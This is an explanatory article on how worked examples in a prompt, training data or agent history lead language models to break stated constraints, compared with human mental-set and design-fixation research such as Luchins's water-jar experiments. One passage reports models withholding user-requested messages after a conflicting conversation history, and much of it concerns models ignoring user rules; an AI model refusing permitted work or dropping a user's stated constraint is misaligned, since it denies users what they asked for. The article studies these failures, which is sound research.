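# When examples lead language models to ignore stated constraints

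## Examples, instructions and constraints in a language model's input

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes what text is likely to follow. People direct it by stating what they want and by showing it examples. An example, also called a demonstration, is a worked case, such as a question with its answer or a task with the steps that solved it. A constraint is a stated requirement that limits which answers or methods are acceptable. Examples and constraints usually agree, but when they conflict, a model may use the method in the examples even though the constraint forbids it.

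People do something similar. They tend to keep using a practised method when it is no longer the best one or no longer works, which psychologists call the set effect, or *Einstellung*. In design fixation, people copy features from an example design, including faulty or forbidden ones.

A small programming task illustrates most of what follows. A user asks for Python code to sort a list of numbers and adds a rule: "sort this list without the built-in sort function". With the built-in function, `sorted([5, 2, 9])` returns `[2, 5, 9]`. To obey the rule, the model has to write the procedure itself, for instance as a loop that inserts each number in turn at the right place among the earlier ones. The input also contains three solved sorting tasks, and all three solutions call `sorted`.

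### The parts of the input

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, this is true of every language model, whether or not its developers trained it for chat. Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, which it learns to continue, and then usually train it further on conversations. Software joins the messages of a conversation into one sequence and inserts special tokens that mark where each message begins and whose it is. A rule and an example therefore reach the model in the same form, and differ only in these markers, their wording and their order.

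The markers assign each message a role. A system prompt, usually at the beginning, gives directions for the whole conversation. User messages contain requests, assistant messages contain the model's earlier replies, and tool messages contain the output of programs the model has called. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks these sources. System messages come from OpenAI and outrank messages from application developers, which outrank messages from users. Assistant and tool messages have no authority. Under this ranking, an earlier reply that calls `sorted` cannot cancel a user's rule against it, though OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully match the document.

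OpenAI lets developers send conversations containing assistant messages that its model didn't write, and Microsoft suggests using invented exchanges between a user and an assistant to supply examples. The three sorting examples could therefore go in the system prompt, in the user's message, or in earlier turns of the conversation, written as if the model had already answered three times.

### How examples reach the model

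Examples influence a language model most directly through its prompt. They can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This is called in-context learning. One explanation, given in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that the examples activate knowledge the model acquired in pre-training.

Examples can also override such knowledge. Wei and Zhou (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reported tests with swapped labels, in which a text with a positive tone might carry the label "negative". As the share of swapped labels rose, the accuracy of one large model fell from 90% to 22.5%, because it followed the examples. The accuracy of small models hardly changed. Nobody had told these models to disregard the examples, so following them was a defensible reading of the task. Anthropic's *Prompting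 best practices* recommends that developers vary their examples enough to keep its Claude models from picking up unintended patterns, and use tags to separate the examples from instructions. Three solutions that all call `sorted` lack this variety.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, uses examples to change the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce example answers. In preference training, often done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), they use pairs of answers and raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's. Developers rely on such training to make models follow instructions, but it does not always work. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) focuses on failures in which a model gives the usual correct answer although the instruction asks for something else. If thousands of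 training answers sort lists with `sorted`, the model already tends to use it before the user types anything, and nothing in the input shows where that tendency came from.

Agents open another route. An AI agent is a model that acts in steps, such as running a command or editing a file, and receives the result of each step before it chooses the next. Its trajectory is the record of those actions and results. In the notation of *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), the trajectory after *t* steps is

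τₜ = ((a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ)),

where each *a* is an action and each *o* the observation that came back. The agent draws action *t* + 1 from a probability distribution that depends on the user's task and on τₜ. Every action thus becomes input for the ones after it, and a coding agent that has called `sorted` in three files has in effect written three examples for itself.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe agents that store such records of tasks, trajectories and outcomes, and retrieve some of them when a new task arrives. The stored runs are not necessarily correct. Other agents keep a lesson inferred from past runs, which here might be "sort lists with `sorted`", but Wang and colleagues point out that a rule that worked in one task may depend on conditions that another task lacks. People can also supply the record through programming by demonstration,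 which *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) connects to language-model agents. A user performs a task while the system records it, and the recording becomes a procedure for the agent.

### Contradictory and formerly valid examples

Whether the sorting examples were wrong at the time depends on when the rule began to apply.

Contradictory examples are examples that break a constraint stated in the same input. For instance, a user might say at the start that no answer in the conversation may use the built-in sorting function, then give three sorting tasks with answers that call `sorted`, followed by a fourth list to sort. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested models on inputs of this kind. A user message told the model how to answer every question in the conversation, for example by translating it into Russian. Between 1 and 50 prepared assistant turns then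 did something else, such as translating into French, and the model had to answer one more question. The paper measured the instruction-following rate, which is the share of trials in which the model obeys the instruction instead of copying the examples. When the required answer was a fixed word or sentence, the average rate ranged from 1% to 99% across 13 models.

Formerly valid examples use a method that was allowed in their own task but breaks a constraint on the new one. Here the user asks for three sorted lists with no restriction, and the answers call `sorted`, as most Python programmers would. Only the fourth request includes the constraint that rules out `sorted`.

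| Part of the input | Contradictory examples | Formerly valid examples |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The rule, for every task | No rule |
| Three solved tasks | Call `sorted`, against the rule | Call `sorted`; nothing forbids it |
| Last request | Sort a fourth list | Sort a fourth list, with the rule |

Formerly valid examples resemble the experiments on people more closely than contradictory examples do. In the water-jar experiments, the classic studies of the set effect, participants practised a method that solved a series of measuring problems, then met problems for which it was needlessly long or useless. They broke no instructions while practising. Contradictory examples, however, show a rule being broken repeatedly without objection. A model that copies them may be persisting in a method, but it may also be inferring that the rule does not count. The parallel with formerly valid examples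 is still imperfect, because the water-jar participants were free to use the old method, whereas the user in the sorting task has forbidden it.

### The effect as a difference between two rates

Suppose that a model calls `sorted` in 62% of trials in which the rule and the conflicting examples are both present. The figure alone does not show that the examples were responsible, because the model might often break the rule anyway. An example-induced violation is a breach of a constraint that the model would have kept had the examples been neutral. An experimenter can estimate the size of the effect by running the same tasks under both conditions and subtracting:

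effect = P(violation | constraint, conflicting examples) − P(violation | constraint, neutral examples)

P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The neutral examples must match the conflicting ones in number and length. In an invented case with 100 trials per condition, the model breaks the constraint in 62 trials after conflicting examples and 8 after neutral ones, so the effect is 62% − 8% = 54 percentage points. At this sample size, the 95% confidence interval is about 43 to 65 points.

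Three conversions of temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, written out at the same length as the sorting solutions, are more suitable as neutral examples than solutions that sort with a handwritten loop or find the largest number with Python's built-in `max`. Three handwritten sorting loops would show the rule being followed, which would probably lower the second rate and so inflate the difference. The `max` solutions might encourage the model to use built-in functions in general.

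The subtraction gives only a net figure, because conflicting examples may cause some breaches and prevent others. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports both effects in a related comparison. Three models attempted 48 tasks each, with their own earlier replies either kept in the input or removed. In 34 of the 144 model-task pairs, the model succeeded only without its replies, and in 5 it succeeded only with them. The replies did harm in nearly 24% of pairs, but the net loss was 29 pairs, or about 20 percentage points. Removing replies also shortens the input, so this design cannot separate the effect of their content from that of their length.

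The neutral condition rules out inability as the cause of violations. A model that cannot write a sorting loop will call `sorted` whatever the examples show, so its violation rate will be high in both conditions. The invented 8% indicates a model that can nearly always obey. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) reports a similar check on models asked to write messages that reversed the direction an earlier conversation had taken on a personnel decision. Some models withheld the messages. When the same request was the only message in the conversation, all five models in this check complied every time, with 55 of 55 emails in favour of rehiring and 75 of 75 announcements closing the role.

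Keeping the number and length of examples equal rules out the burden of a long or complicated input as an explanation. Such an input can lower scores considerably even when nothing in it conflicts. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored models on nine tasks with all instructions in a single user message, then with instructions spread over several kinds of message but in agreement, and finally with instructions in conflict. The average score of Meta's Llama-3.1 70B fell from 92.3 to 78.8 to 14.0. Anyone comparing only the first and last scores would attribute the whole fall of 78.3 points to conflict, although 13.5 of those points were lost before any instructions conflicted. In one experiment, *IHDec* (2026) kept the earlier assistant turns but replaced their content with the same noncommittal filler, which reduced the decline in obedience to the system prompt over successive turns.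 Filler in the sorting task would have to be as long as the solutions it replaces.

The distance between the rule and the question is a separate factor from the pattern set by the examples. Camassa and Shiller note that each added turn in their test both strengthens the pattern and pushes the instruction further back. Replacing those turns with neutral ones of the same length would keep the rule equally far from the last question in both conditions. Position can decide a conflict even without examples. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 models pairs of conflicting instructions. The models followed the earlier instruction 72% to 95% of the time when both were in a single message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages.

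This also limits comparisons between contradictory and formerly valid examples, because the rule comes before the first kind and after the second. Each layout therefore needs its own neutral condition. A stricter test would put the rule last in both layouts and change only the clause that says whether the rule applied to the earlier tasks as well or applies from now on. In fine-tuning, distance has no meaning because the examples are not in the input. The neutral condition there is a second copy of the model, trained on the same number of neutral examples of the same length.

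### Slow methods, breaches and withdrawn rules

A model can copy a demonstrated method without breaking any rule. Suppose the three examples sort with a handwritten loop and the fourth request has no restrictions. A model that writes another loop produces correct but unnecessarily long code. This is the mildest form of the set effect, and experimenters can measure it by counting steps. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025), examples improved three models' performance on mathematics problems but left the number of steps unchanged. Step counts measure efficiency, so a poor result doesn't mean that a model ignored a constraint.

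The model breaks the rule if it calls the built-in function while the rule is in force. A program can search the code for the call, but the experimenter has to decide beforehand whether `numbers.sort()`, Python's other built-in way of sorting a list, also counts. Some replies contain no code, so they neither follow nor break the rule. Where Camassa and Shiller used another model as judge, they left ambiguous replies out of the instruction-following rate and reported them separately, so subtracting that rate from 100% does not give the violation rate over all trials.

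The hardest outcome to classify is a reply that disregards the rule because the user seems to have dropped it. If the user writes "any method is fine now" before the fourth list, a call to `sorted` is correct. Under OpenAI's specification, an instruction lapses when a later message of equal authority contradicts it or makes it irrelevant, and when in doubt, the model should assume that the earlier context still matters. By that standard, three assistant replies that call `sorted` do not make the rule lapse. Three examples that the user typed into the same message as the rule are less clear, because the mixed signal then comes from the user, whose wishes the model is supposed to follow. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a user first tells the model to leave out all sender names and then asks who the sender was.

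The replies seldom show which reading the model adopted. Laddha and colleagues searched for phrases that flag or hedge a conflict and found them in at most 2.92% of the replies that settled on one of two instructions. It is better for experimenters to rule out the lenient reading in advance by repeating the rule in the last request, unless the examples were formerly valid, in which case the rule is already there.

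## Mental set and design fixation in people

The American psychologist Abraham Luchins named the set effect and published his experiments on it in 1942. He asked people to measure out an amount of water with three jars of known size. The jars had no markings, so people could only fill a jar to the brim and pour from it into another, which amounts to adding and subtracting the three sizes.

### The water-jar task

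Participants start with a series of set problems, all of which require the same long method. In one of them, jars A, B and C can hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solver fills B, then pours off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units. The formula for this method is B − A − 2C.

Next come critical problems, which can be solved by either the long method or a much shorter one. *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness and rigid thinking, used a critical problem with jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and a target of 18, which is A + C. An extinction problem looks the same, but the long method gives the wrong amount. The psychologist Steven Smith, in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*, gives an example from Luchins with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25.

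| Problem | A | B | C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | Shorter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Critical | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C = 18 |
| Extinction | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C = 25 |

None of these problems forbids any method. A critical problem tests whether people give up a method that works but is slow, and an extinction problem tests whether they give up one that no longer works. The sorting task falls between the two, because its rule forbids `sorted` but the function still returns the correct list. A programmer who forgets the rule therefore can't tell from the result that anything is wrong.

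In one of Luchins's groups of college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to the first two critical problems used the long method. The students then tried an extinction problem, which should have shown them that the method could fail, but they still used it in more than 60% of their solutions to the last two critical problems. Sheridan and Reingold (2013) report in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* that many participants declared the extinction problem impossible, while a control group that had not done the introductory problems solved it easily.

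Luchins also warned some groups, "don't be blind". The warning didn't say which method to use or avoid. According to the review in Neroni and Crilly (2020), *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation*, it reduced the effect by about 55% but did not eliminate it.

### How much practice a set needs

Luchins stated that the number of set problems made no difference beyond the first, but gave no systematic evidence. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested the claim on students at a private university in the American Midwest. They recruited 107 students, dropped 10 because of errors in the procedure and 16 who already knew the water-jar problems, and analysed the remaining 81.

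Every student saw a sample problem and then solved 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 set problems, depending on their randomly assigned group. They were then given two critical problems, one extinction problem and two more critical problems. Students were told to work quickly without losing accuracy. The table gives three figures for each group: the percentage that used the short method on both critical problems before the extinction problem, the percentage that solved the extinction problem, and the percentage that used the short method on both critical problems after it.

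| Number of set problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method, both critical problems before | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved extinction problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Short method, both critical problems after | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

Of the 81 students, 79 solved both of the first pair of critical problems correctly, so the first row of percentages reflects only their choice of method. A single set problem cut the share using the short method from 76% to 22%, and 39 more cut it by only another 15 points. Luchins was nearly right on this measure but wrong on the other two. Nearly all students could still solve the extinction problem after 10 set problems, but only 75% could after 20 and 43% after 40. The share that switched to the short method after the extinction problem fell with every increase in practice.

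Crooks and McNeil estimated that each additional set problem lowered the odds of solving the extinction problem by a factor of 1.10. They also scored each student out of five, with one point for each critical problem solved the short way and one for solving the extinction problem. Scores averaged 2.80 and fell roughly linearly as practice increased.

The groups were small. The published percentages and totals fit together only if the group with 40 set problems had 14 members, 6 of whom (43%) solved the extinction problem. The 95% confidence interval for that percentage runs from about 21% to 67%. The trend on the extinction problem was barely statistically significant (*p* = .048), but the evidence for a trend in the overall score is much stronger (*p* < .001).

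Tiredness is another possible cause, since students with 40 set problems worked for longer. Crooks and McNeil doubt that it mattered much, because the difference in total time never exceeded 30 minutes and students solved their fortieth set problem faster than their first. They concede that they did not rule it out. A group that worked through 40 unrelated sums of the same length could have served as a control.

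The result also bears on two theories of why practice makes people inflexible. In one, each repetition strengthens the memory of the old strategy until it outweighs the information in the current problem, so flexibility should keep falling. The other adds a second, conscious system. Once a strategy is automatic, it takes less attention, which leaves people more capacity to reflect and override it, so flexibility should fall at first and recover later. This happens in experiments with babies who search for a hidden object, where the recovery begins after between 6 and 11 repetitions. Crooks and McNeil found no recovery up to 40 problems. They suggest that their students may have needed still more practice, or a push such as Luchins's warning. They also suggest, but did not test, that such a warning might help most after long practice.

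### Where people look

A mental set can form after a few minutes of repetition, as in the water-jar experiments, or over years of experience. *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* (2018) calls the first kind short-term and the second long-term. For a language model, the nearest equivalents of the repetition and the experience are examples in the prompt and examples in the training data.

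Chess players have a long-term mental set. In 2007, the psychologists Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet recorded the eye movements of five expert players as they looked for the quickest win in a position. The position allowed the smothered mate, a famous five-move sequence in which a player sacrifices the queen to trap the opposing king, but a less familiar sequence won in three moves. After 37 seconds on average, all five players insisted that the smothered mate was the quickest win. Bilalić and McLeod describe the study in Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*.

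The players said they had looked for a shorter win, and evidently believed it, but recordings of their eye movements showed that they had kept looking at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. When the researchers changed the position so that only the three-move win worked, the same players first looked at the familiar squares, saw that the sequence failed, then looked elsewhere and found the shorter win without trouble. This showed that they had the skill to find it. One player refused to believe that the shorter win had also been available in the first position.

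Five players is a very small sample, but Sheridan and Reingold obtained similar results with 17 experts and 17 novices. In one of their positions, the familiar move was good but second best, and the players rarely looked at the squares that would have revealed the better one. In another, the familiar move was an obvious blunder, and all the experts and most of the novices found the alternative. Some of the strongest players also found the better move when the familiar one was good, though Bilalić and McLeod add that even grandmasters failed when the position was tricky enough.

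Water-jar problems allow the same kind of measurement. In *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure* (2022), a study of 60 undergraduates at Nagoya University, one display has five jars, A to E, with 65, 63, 79, 24 and 41 units, and the target is 14. The trained procedure is C − D − E and the shortcut is C − A, so anyone who looks only at the jars in the trained procedure will miss jar A. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* (2022), which discusses such experiments, suggests that people who never change their method do keep their attention on the jars of the standard solution. When people think aloud, they repeatedly start with the wrong jar, even while they are looking for another way.

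These results make it harder to attribute persistence to laziness or disobedience. They also suggest that experts look for another approach when they see the familiar sequence fail, but have no prompt to do so when it succeeds. A forbidden method that still produces the right answer gives no such prompt either, so the person has to remember the rule and check the answer against it.

### A rational explanation

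Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*, question whether the set effect is a defect. They reconstructed the data in Luchins's thesis, including the conditions in which he told people to pay more attention, varied the number of problems, mixed problem types or imposed time pressure. They showed that one model could reproduce all the effects he observed.

The model is resource-rational, meaning that it treats people as making good use of limited time and mental effort. A person starts a problem with preferences from earlier problems and takes time to adjust them towards what works best on the new one. Binz and Schulz name three principles: people prefer solutions that take little physical effort, they avoid thinking that takes a lot of effort, and they learn what kind of problem to expect. When Binz and Schulz removed any one of these principles, the model no longer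 reproduced all of Luchins's results.

Models of this family often have the form

π(*m*) = *p*(*m*) · exp(β · *U*(*m*)) / *Z*.

Here π(*m*) is the probability that the person uses method *m*, *p*(*m*) is the strength of the existing habit, and *U*(*m*) is how well the method works on the current problem. The parameter β represents how much time and effort the person can put into departing from habit, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

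Suppose, as an invented example, that β is 1. On a critical problem, the short method saves some effort and is better than the long one by 1 unit. On an extinction problem, the long method gives a wrong answer, so the short one is better by 4 units. Someone with no habit either way chooses the short method 73% of the time on the critical problem and 98% on the extinction problem. After practice has shifted the habit to 95% for the long method and 5% for the short one, they choose the short method 13% of the time on the critical problem and 74% on the extinction problem.

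Those values are close to what Crooks and McNeil found without practice (76% and 95%) and after 20 set problems (12% and 75%). The agreement is not evidence for the model, because anyone can pick numbers that fit. But it shows how a change in habit alone could lead most people to use the long method on critical problems and still leave most of them able to solve the extinction problem. In the model, forbidding a method lowers its *U* but does not weaken the habit. Whether people obey then depends on how much the rule matters to them and how much time they have.

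Binz and Schulz object to the assumption, made by most earlier researchers, that the shortest solution is the best one, because finding it also takes time and effort. A student who already has a working formula may spend more time looking for a better one than it would save. The argument is persuasive for critical problems, where the long method requires only a few extra sums. It is less persuasive for the extinction problem, or when the familiar method is forbidden, because saving effort then produces a wrong or unacceptable answer.

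### Designers and forbidden features

*Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* (2022) distinguishes optional switches, where the old method still works but a better one is available, from forced switches, where the old method has failed or somebody has told the person to change. Even young children handle forced switches well. Results from research on design fixation are more mixed, although the forced-switch finding suggests that adults who have read a plain prohibition should have little difficulty following it.

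Research on design fixation began with a 1991 paper by Jansson and Smith. They asked engineering design students to sketch as many ideas as they could for a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people or a disposable coffee cup that does not spill. Half of the students first saw an example design. According to Smith's later summary, both halves produced the same number of designs, but the students who had seen an example were far more likely to include its features. They also copied its faults. The example measuring cup lacked a necessary overflow device, and students who had seen it tended to leave the device out.

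Jansson and Smith's coffee cup experiment comes closest to testing a stated constraint. *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, part of an online collection of design problems, reproduces the brief, which called for a cheap, durable cup that works with one hand and does "not include straws or mouthpieces". The example design had both, and students who saw it put these features into their own cups despite the ban. In a further experiment, Jansson and Smith found design fixation in professional engineers too.

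The cup is a contradictory example. Neither this experiment nor the water-jar task trains people in a permitted method and then bans it.

Participants who copy an example that contradicts the instructions may do so on purpose, reasoning that the experimenters showed it to them because they wanted something like it. According to *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017), researchers took the copying to be inadvertent because the copied features were deliberately bad.

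Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) tested that possibility in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*. Participants had 20 minutes to invent toys and 20 minutes to invent animals for an imaginary planet. Before each task, some of them had 90 seconds to study three examples that shared three features. The example animals all had four legs, antennae and a tail. In the first experiment, with 94 students, both groups drew about three animals each. Tails appeared on 37% of the animals drawn by people who had seen examples and 15% of those drawn by people who had not. Antennae appeared on 17% and 5%, and the gap for four legs was smaller, at 19% to 14%. In a second experiment, a 23-minute task between the examples and the drawing did not significantly weaken the overall effect.

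In the third experiment, Smith and colleagues told one group to make its ideas very different from the examples. This group conformed to the examples as much as participants who had no such instruction. Another group, told to produce similar ideas, conformed more. If people had copied because they thought they were supposed to, the instruction to be different should have reduced the copying.

The test is weaker evidence about whether people ignore constraints than it looks. Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly (2018), in *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies*, point out that the instruction neither forbade nor required any feature, so participants could interpret it in various ways. Someone could draw an animal with six eyes and wings, think it very different from the examples, and still give it a tail. Conformity to examples is well supported, and Marsh, Landau and Hicks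 (1996) observed it in three further experiments in *How Examples May (and May Not) Constrain Creativity*. Ward, Patterson and colleagues (2002) list other cases in which people copied features despite instructions not to, including when designing carpets.

Smith attributes the copying to competition in memory. A task calls up several possible responses, and recent or frequent use strengthens one, so it comes to mind first and crowds out the others. In an experiment Smith and Tindell published in 1997, people who had recently read the word "analogy" had great difficulty completing the fragment `A_L__GY`, whose answer is "allergy". Explicit warnings to keep such words out of mind did not solve the problem. Competition in memory explains why a designer who has just seen a straw thinks of one, but it explains less well why the designer leaves it in the drawing, since anyone can compare a finished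 sketch with the brief and cross the straw out.

### When an instruction helps

Some instructions reduce copying. Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005), in *Following the wrong footsteps*, gave design problems to people without design expertise. In the first experiment, 89 participants thought aloud as they worked. A control group saw no example, a second group saw an example with a description of its faults, and a third saw an example with an instruction to avoid the faulty parts. The second group tended to follow the example, including its faults, even though participants had consulted the problem instructions. The instruction to avoid the faults reduced this effect, both in this experiment and in a second one with 60 people who worked silently.

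The second and third groups differed only in what they heard about similar faults, so comparing them separates the effect of knowing that a part is bad from the effect of being told to leave it out. People who knew that a part was bad still copied it, but those who were also told to leave it out did so less. This is the best human evidence that a specific ban can work against an example, although Jansson and Smith's students copied straws and mouthpieces despite a specific ban on both.

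Vasconcelos and colleagues studied this question with 303 first-year engineering students at the University of Cambridge. They asked the students to find ways for growing children to avoid needing a series of larger bicycles. The students had three minutes to think and then ten minutes to sketch and describe their ideas. Most of them saw an example, either a modular bicycle with exchangeable parts or a telescopic one with extendable parts. The researchers gave each example five recognisable structural features, such as an hourglass-shaped frame or wheels without spokes.

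Everyone who saw an example read that it illustrated how to present ideas, and only the next sentence varied between groups. The group with the strictest instruction read "make sure you do not use features from this example in your own work". A second group read a milder request to avoid the features, a third got no instruction, a fourth read that they should consider using the features, and a fifth read that they must. A baseline group of 28 saw no example, and the researchers counted how often the features of either example bicycle appeared in its ideas. The table gives the share of ideas with at least one structural feature of the example.

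| Instruction | Modular bicycle | Telescopic bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| No example shown | 12% | 36% |
| Do not use its features | 8% | 64% |
| Avoid its features | 21% | 38% |
| No instruction | 11% | 36% |
| Consider using its features | 44% | 64% |
| Make sure to use its features | 57% | 62% |

Encouragement clearly increased copying. Discouragement had no significant effect, and Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that positive instructions work better than negative ones. The table suggests a simpler explanation, that the examples alone caused no extra copying of these features, so discouragement had none to prevent. Students who saw an example without any instruction used its features no more often than students who saw no example (11% against 12% for the modular bicycle, and 36% in both groups for the telescopic one). For the modular bicycle, an instruction to copy could raise the figure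 from 11% to 57%, while an instruction not to copy could lower it by at most 11 points.

For the same reason, this experiment does not show that people ignore prohibitions. The discouraged groups copied no more than people who had never seen the example. In the group with the strictest ban on the telescopic features, 64% of ideas had them, compared with 36% in the baseline group, but this is partly because the baseline group had more ideas in total. With 28 students in each group, the strictest-ban group produced 23 ideas with such features out of 36, and the baseline group produced 24 out of 67. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the number of such ideas per student, which was almost the same in both groups.

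The example did narrow the students' thinking in other ways. Students who saw an example averaged between 1.3 and 1.6 ideas, whatever their instructions, compared with 2.4 in the baseline group. Bicycles made up 60% of the baseline group's ideas and at least 84% in every other group. The ban did not prevent this, but it covered only the example's features, so students could still design another bicycle. The baseline students also described many of their ideas in words alone, which is quicker than sketching and makes copied shapes harder to spot.

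The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A prohibition can reduce copying only where the example has increased it. The example increased copying in Chrysikou and Weisberg's study, but it did not increase the use of the structural features in the Cambridge experiment. Extendable parts are an obvious answer to the bicycle problem, and people think of them with or without an example. A feature that people rarely think of on their own would give a clearer measure of copying.

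The wording of the instruction explains less of the difference in results than one might expect. A general request to be different failed in Smith and colleagues' experiment. An instruction not to reproduce the examples failed for Perttula and Sipilä in 2007, but a similar one worked for Yilmaz and colleagues in 2010. Bans on particular features failed in the coffee-cup experiment but worked for Chrysikou and Weisberg. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention that people may overlook an instruction, or wonder why they were shown an example they were told not to use. The experiments also differed in their participants and tasks, and the Cambridge session lasted only ten minutes, while 30 or 60 is typical in this field. None of the experiments varied the wording, the placement of the rule and the strength of the example independently, so the cause of the remaining disagreement is unknown.

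### Warnings about fixation itself

Another approach is to teach people about fixation in general and leave them to guard against it. Howard, Maier and colleagues tried this in *Overcoming Design Fixation Through Education and Creativity Methods* (2013), with 12 teams of master's students working on three of Jansson and Smith's problems. Neroni and Crilly count the outcome as a success. In their third experiment, Smith and colleagues warned participants that examples restrict creativity, and Neroni and Crilly count that warning as a failure.

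Neroni and Crilly suspected that people believe such warnings apply to others but not to themselves. In their online experiment, one group solved water-jar problems and then learned whether they had missed the short solution. A second group read a lecture about fixation that used the same task as an example, and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. A control group did plain arithmetic with jars. All three groups then worked on a different puzzle, which asked them to find the shortest path of words through a grid of letters. Six grids allowed only one long path, the seventh also allowed a short one, and in the eighth only the short one worked.

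On the seventh grid, 92% of the control group took the long path, although the instructions asked for the shortest. The lecture made no difference, as 94% of the people who heard it also took the long path. Among people who had just seen their own performance, 72% did. The researchers had to exclude 59 of the 168 people they recruited, which left about 36 in most groups, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The improvement also did not clearly extend to the last grid, where the practised path no longer worked. About 71% of all participants failed that grid, and the differences between groups were not significant.

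## Language-model tests modelled on the human experiments

Participants in the water-jar experiments learned the long method during the experiment, but a language model may already have the habit before the test begins. If it gives the stock answer to an altered riddle it has not seen before, the habit probably comes from training, and the result is weak evidence of how demonstrations influence the model. Only a test that puts the practice into the model's input can measure that influence. Most of the tests below allow the habitual method and measure whether a model persists with it when a better one exists or when it has stopped working.

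### Equations with a shortcut

In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq and colleagues gave arithmetic equations to GPT-4o and to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Some equations had a shortcut. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, the solver can get 14 by adding up the left side and subtracting 7, or by cancelling the sevens and adding 5 and 9. Other equations were more complex. Each condition had six problems, and in some conditions the model first saw examples of the other type. A model could see complex equations worked out in full and then face one with a shortcut, much as the water-jar participants faced a critical problem.

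Any habit in this design comes from the prompt, so the design is a suitable test of demonstrations. A set effect would show up as extra steps on the shortcut problems after complex examples, but the number of steps did not change. Accuracy mostly went up. These results do not support Haq and colleagues' conclusion that the models have mental sets. Accuracy is also the wrong measure of a set effect, because the long method and the shortcut both give the right answer.

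The results are not good evidence against a set effect either. Each of the six problems changes the success rate by 17 percentage points, and a model that solves all six could still have a true success rate of only 54% (the lower end of the 95% confidence interval). A difference between two conditions is statistically significant only if the model solves at least five more problems in one than in the other; six against two gives *p* = .06 in Fisher's exact test.

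One practice problem cut the rate at which Crooks and McNeil's students chose the shortcut from 76% to 22%. If examples had the same effect on a model, a test with six problems in each condition would detect the change only about one time in five. Step counts give more information than right-or-wrong scores, but a model that always writes out every step will have the same count whatever examples it has seen.

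### Practice within the input

A worked example can mislead a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes an example that split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18, a useful step for making two four-digit numbers as close as possible. The next problem also involved the digits 1 to 8 but was about divisibility by 22. The model reused the split and concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions each add up to 18.

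The paper treats this as an error, but the conclusion is correct if the number uses each digit once. The digits total 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The only such difference these digits allow is 0. The copied step's only flaw is that it omits the requirement that the last digit be even. The case shows how shared wording can lead a model to transfer a method, but it is a poor example of the damage such a transfer can do.

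Examples can also narrow a model's output without causing any error. In one task, models had to write a sentence containing several given words in a given order. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (2025) added a single, deliberately dull example, "My favorite words are A, B, C, and D", and the sentences became considerably less varied. A model that copies this template still obeys the instruction, but its range narrows, as the students' range of ideas did when they saw an example in the Cambridge bicycle experiment.

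*MemTrapBench* (2026) is the nearest match to the water-jar procedure. Its instructions for generating test items call for 30 to 40 turns in which a complex strategy succeeds, followed by a problem that looks similar but has a much simpler solution. The practice turns are formerly valid examples. The instructions also state the aim as "to prove" that long practice produces a mental set, which could encourage items with misleading wording. A fair comparison would also need a neutral condition, with 30 to 40 turns of unrelated work before the same final problem.

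### Rules and tools that change without notice

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a standard psychological test, people match cards by colour, shape or number. They work out the current rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and the rule changes without warning. The habit of sorting by a particular rule forms during the test, so a text version can measure how a model's input influences it.

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) gave models a test modelled on the human experiments, with 102 trials repeated across 30 prompts. Every model was substantially less accurate than people. People stick to the old rule less often once they have inferred the new one, but the models did not do so less often with more exposure to the new rule.

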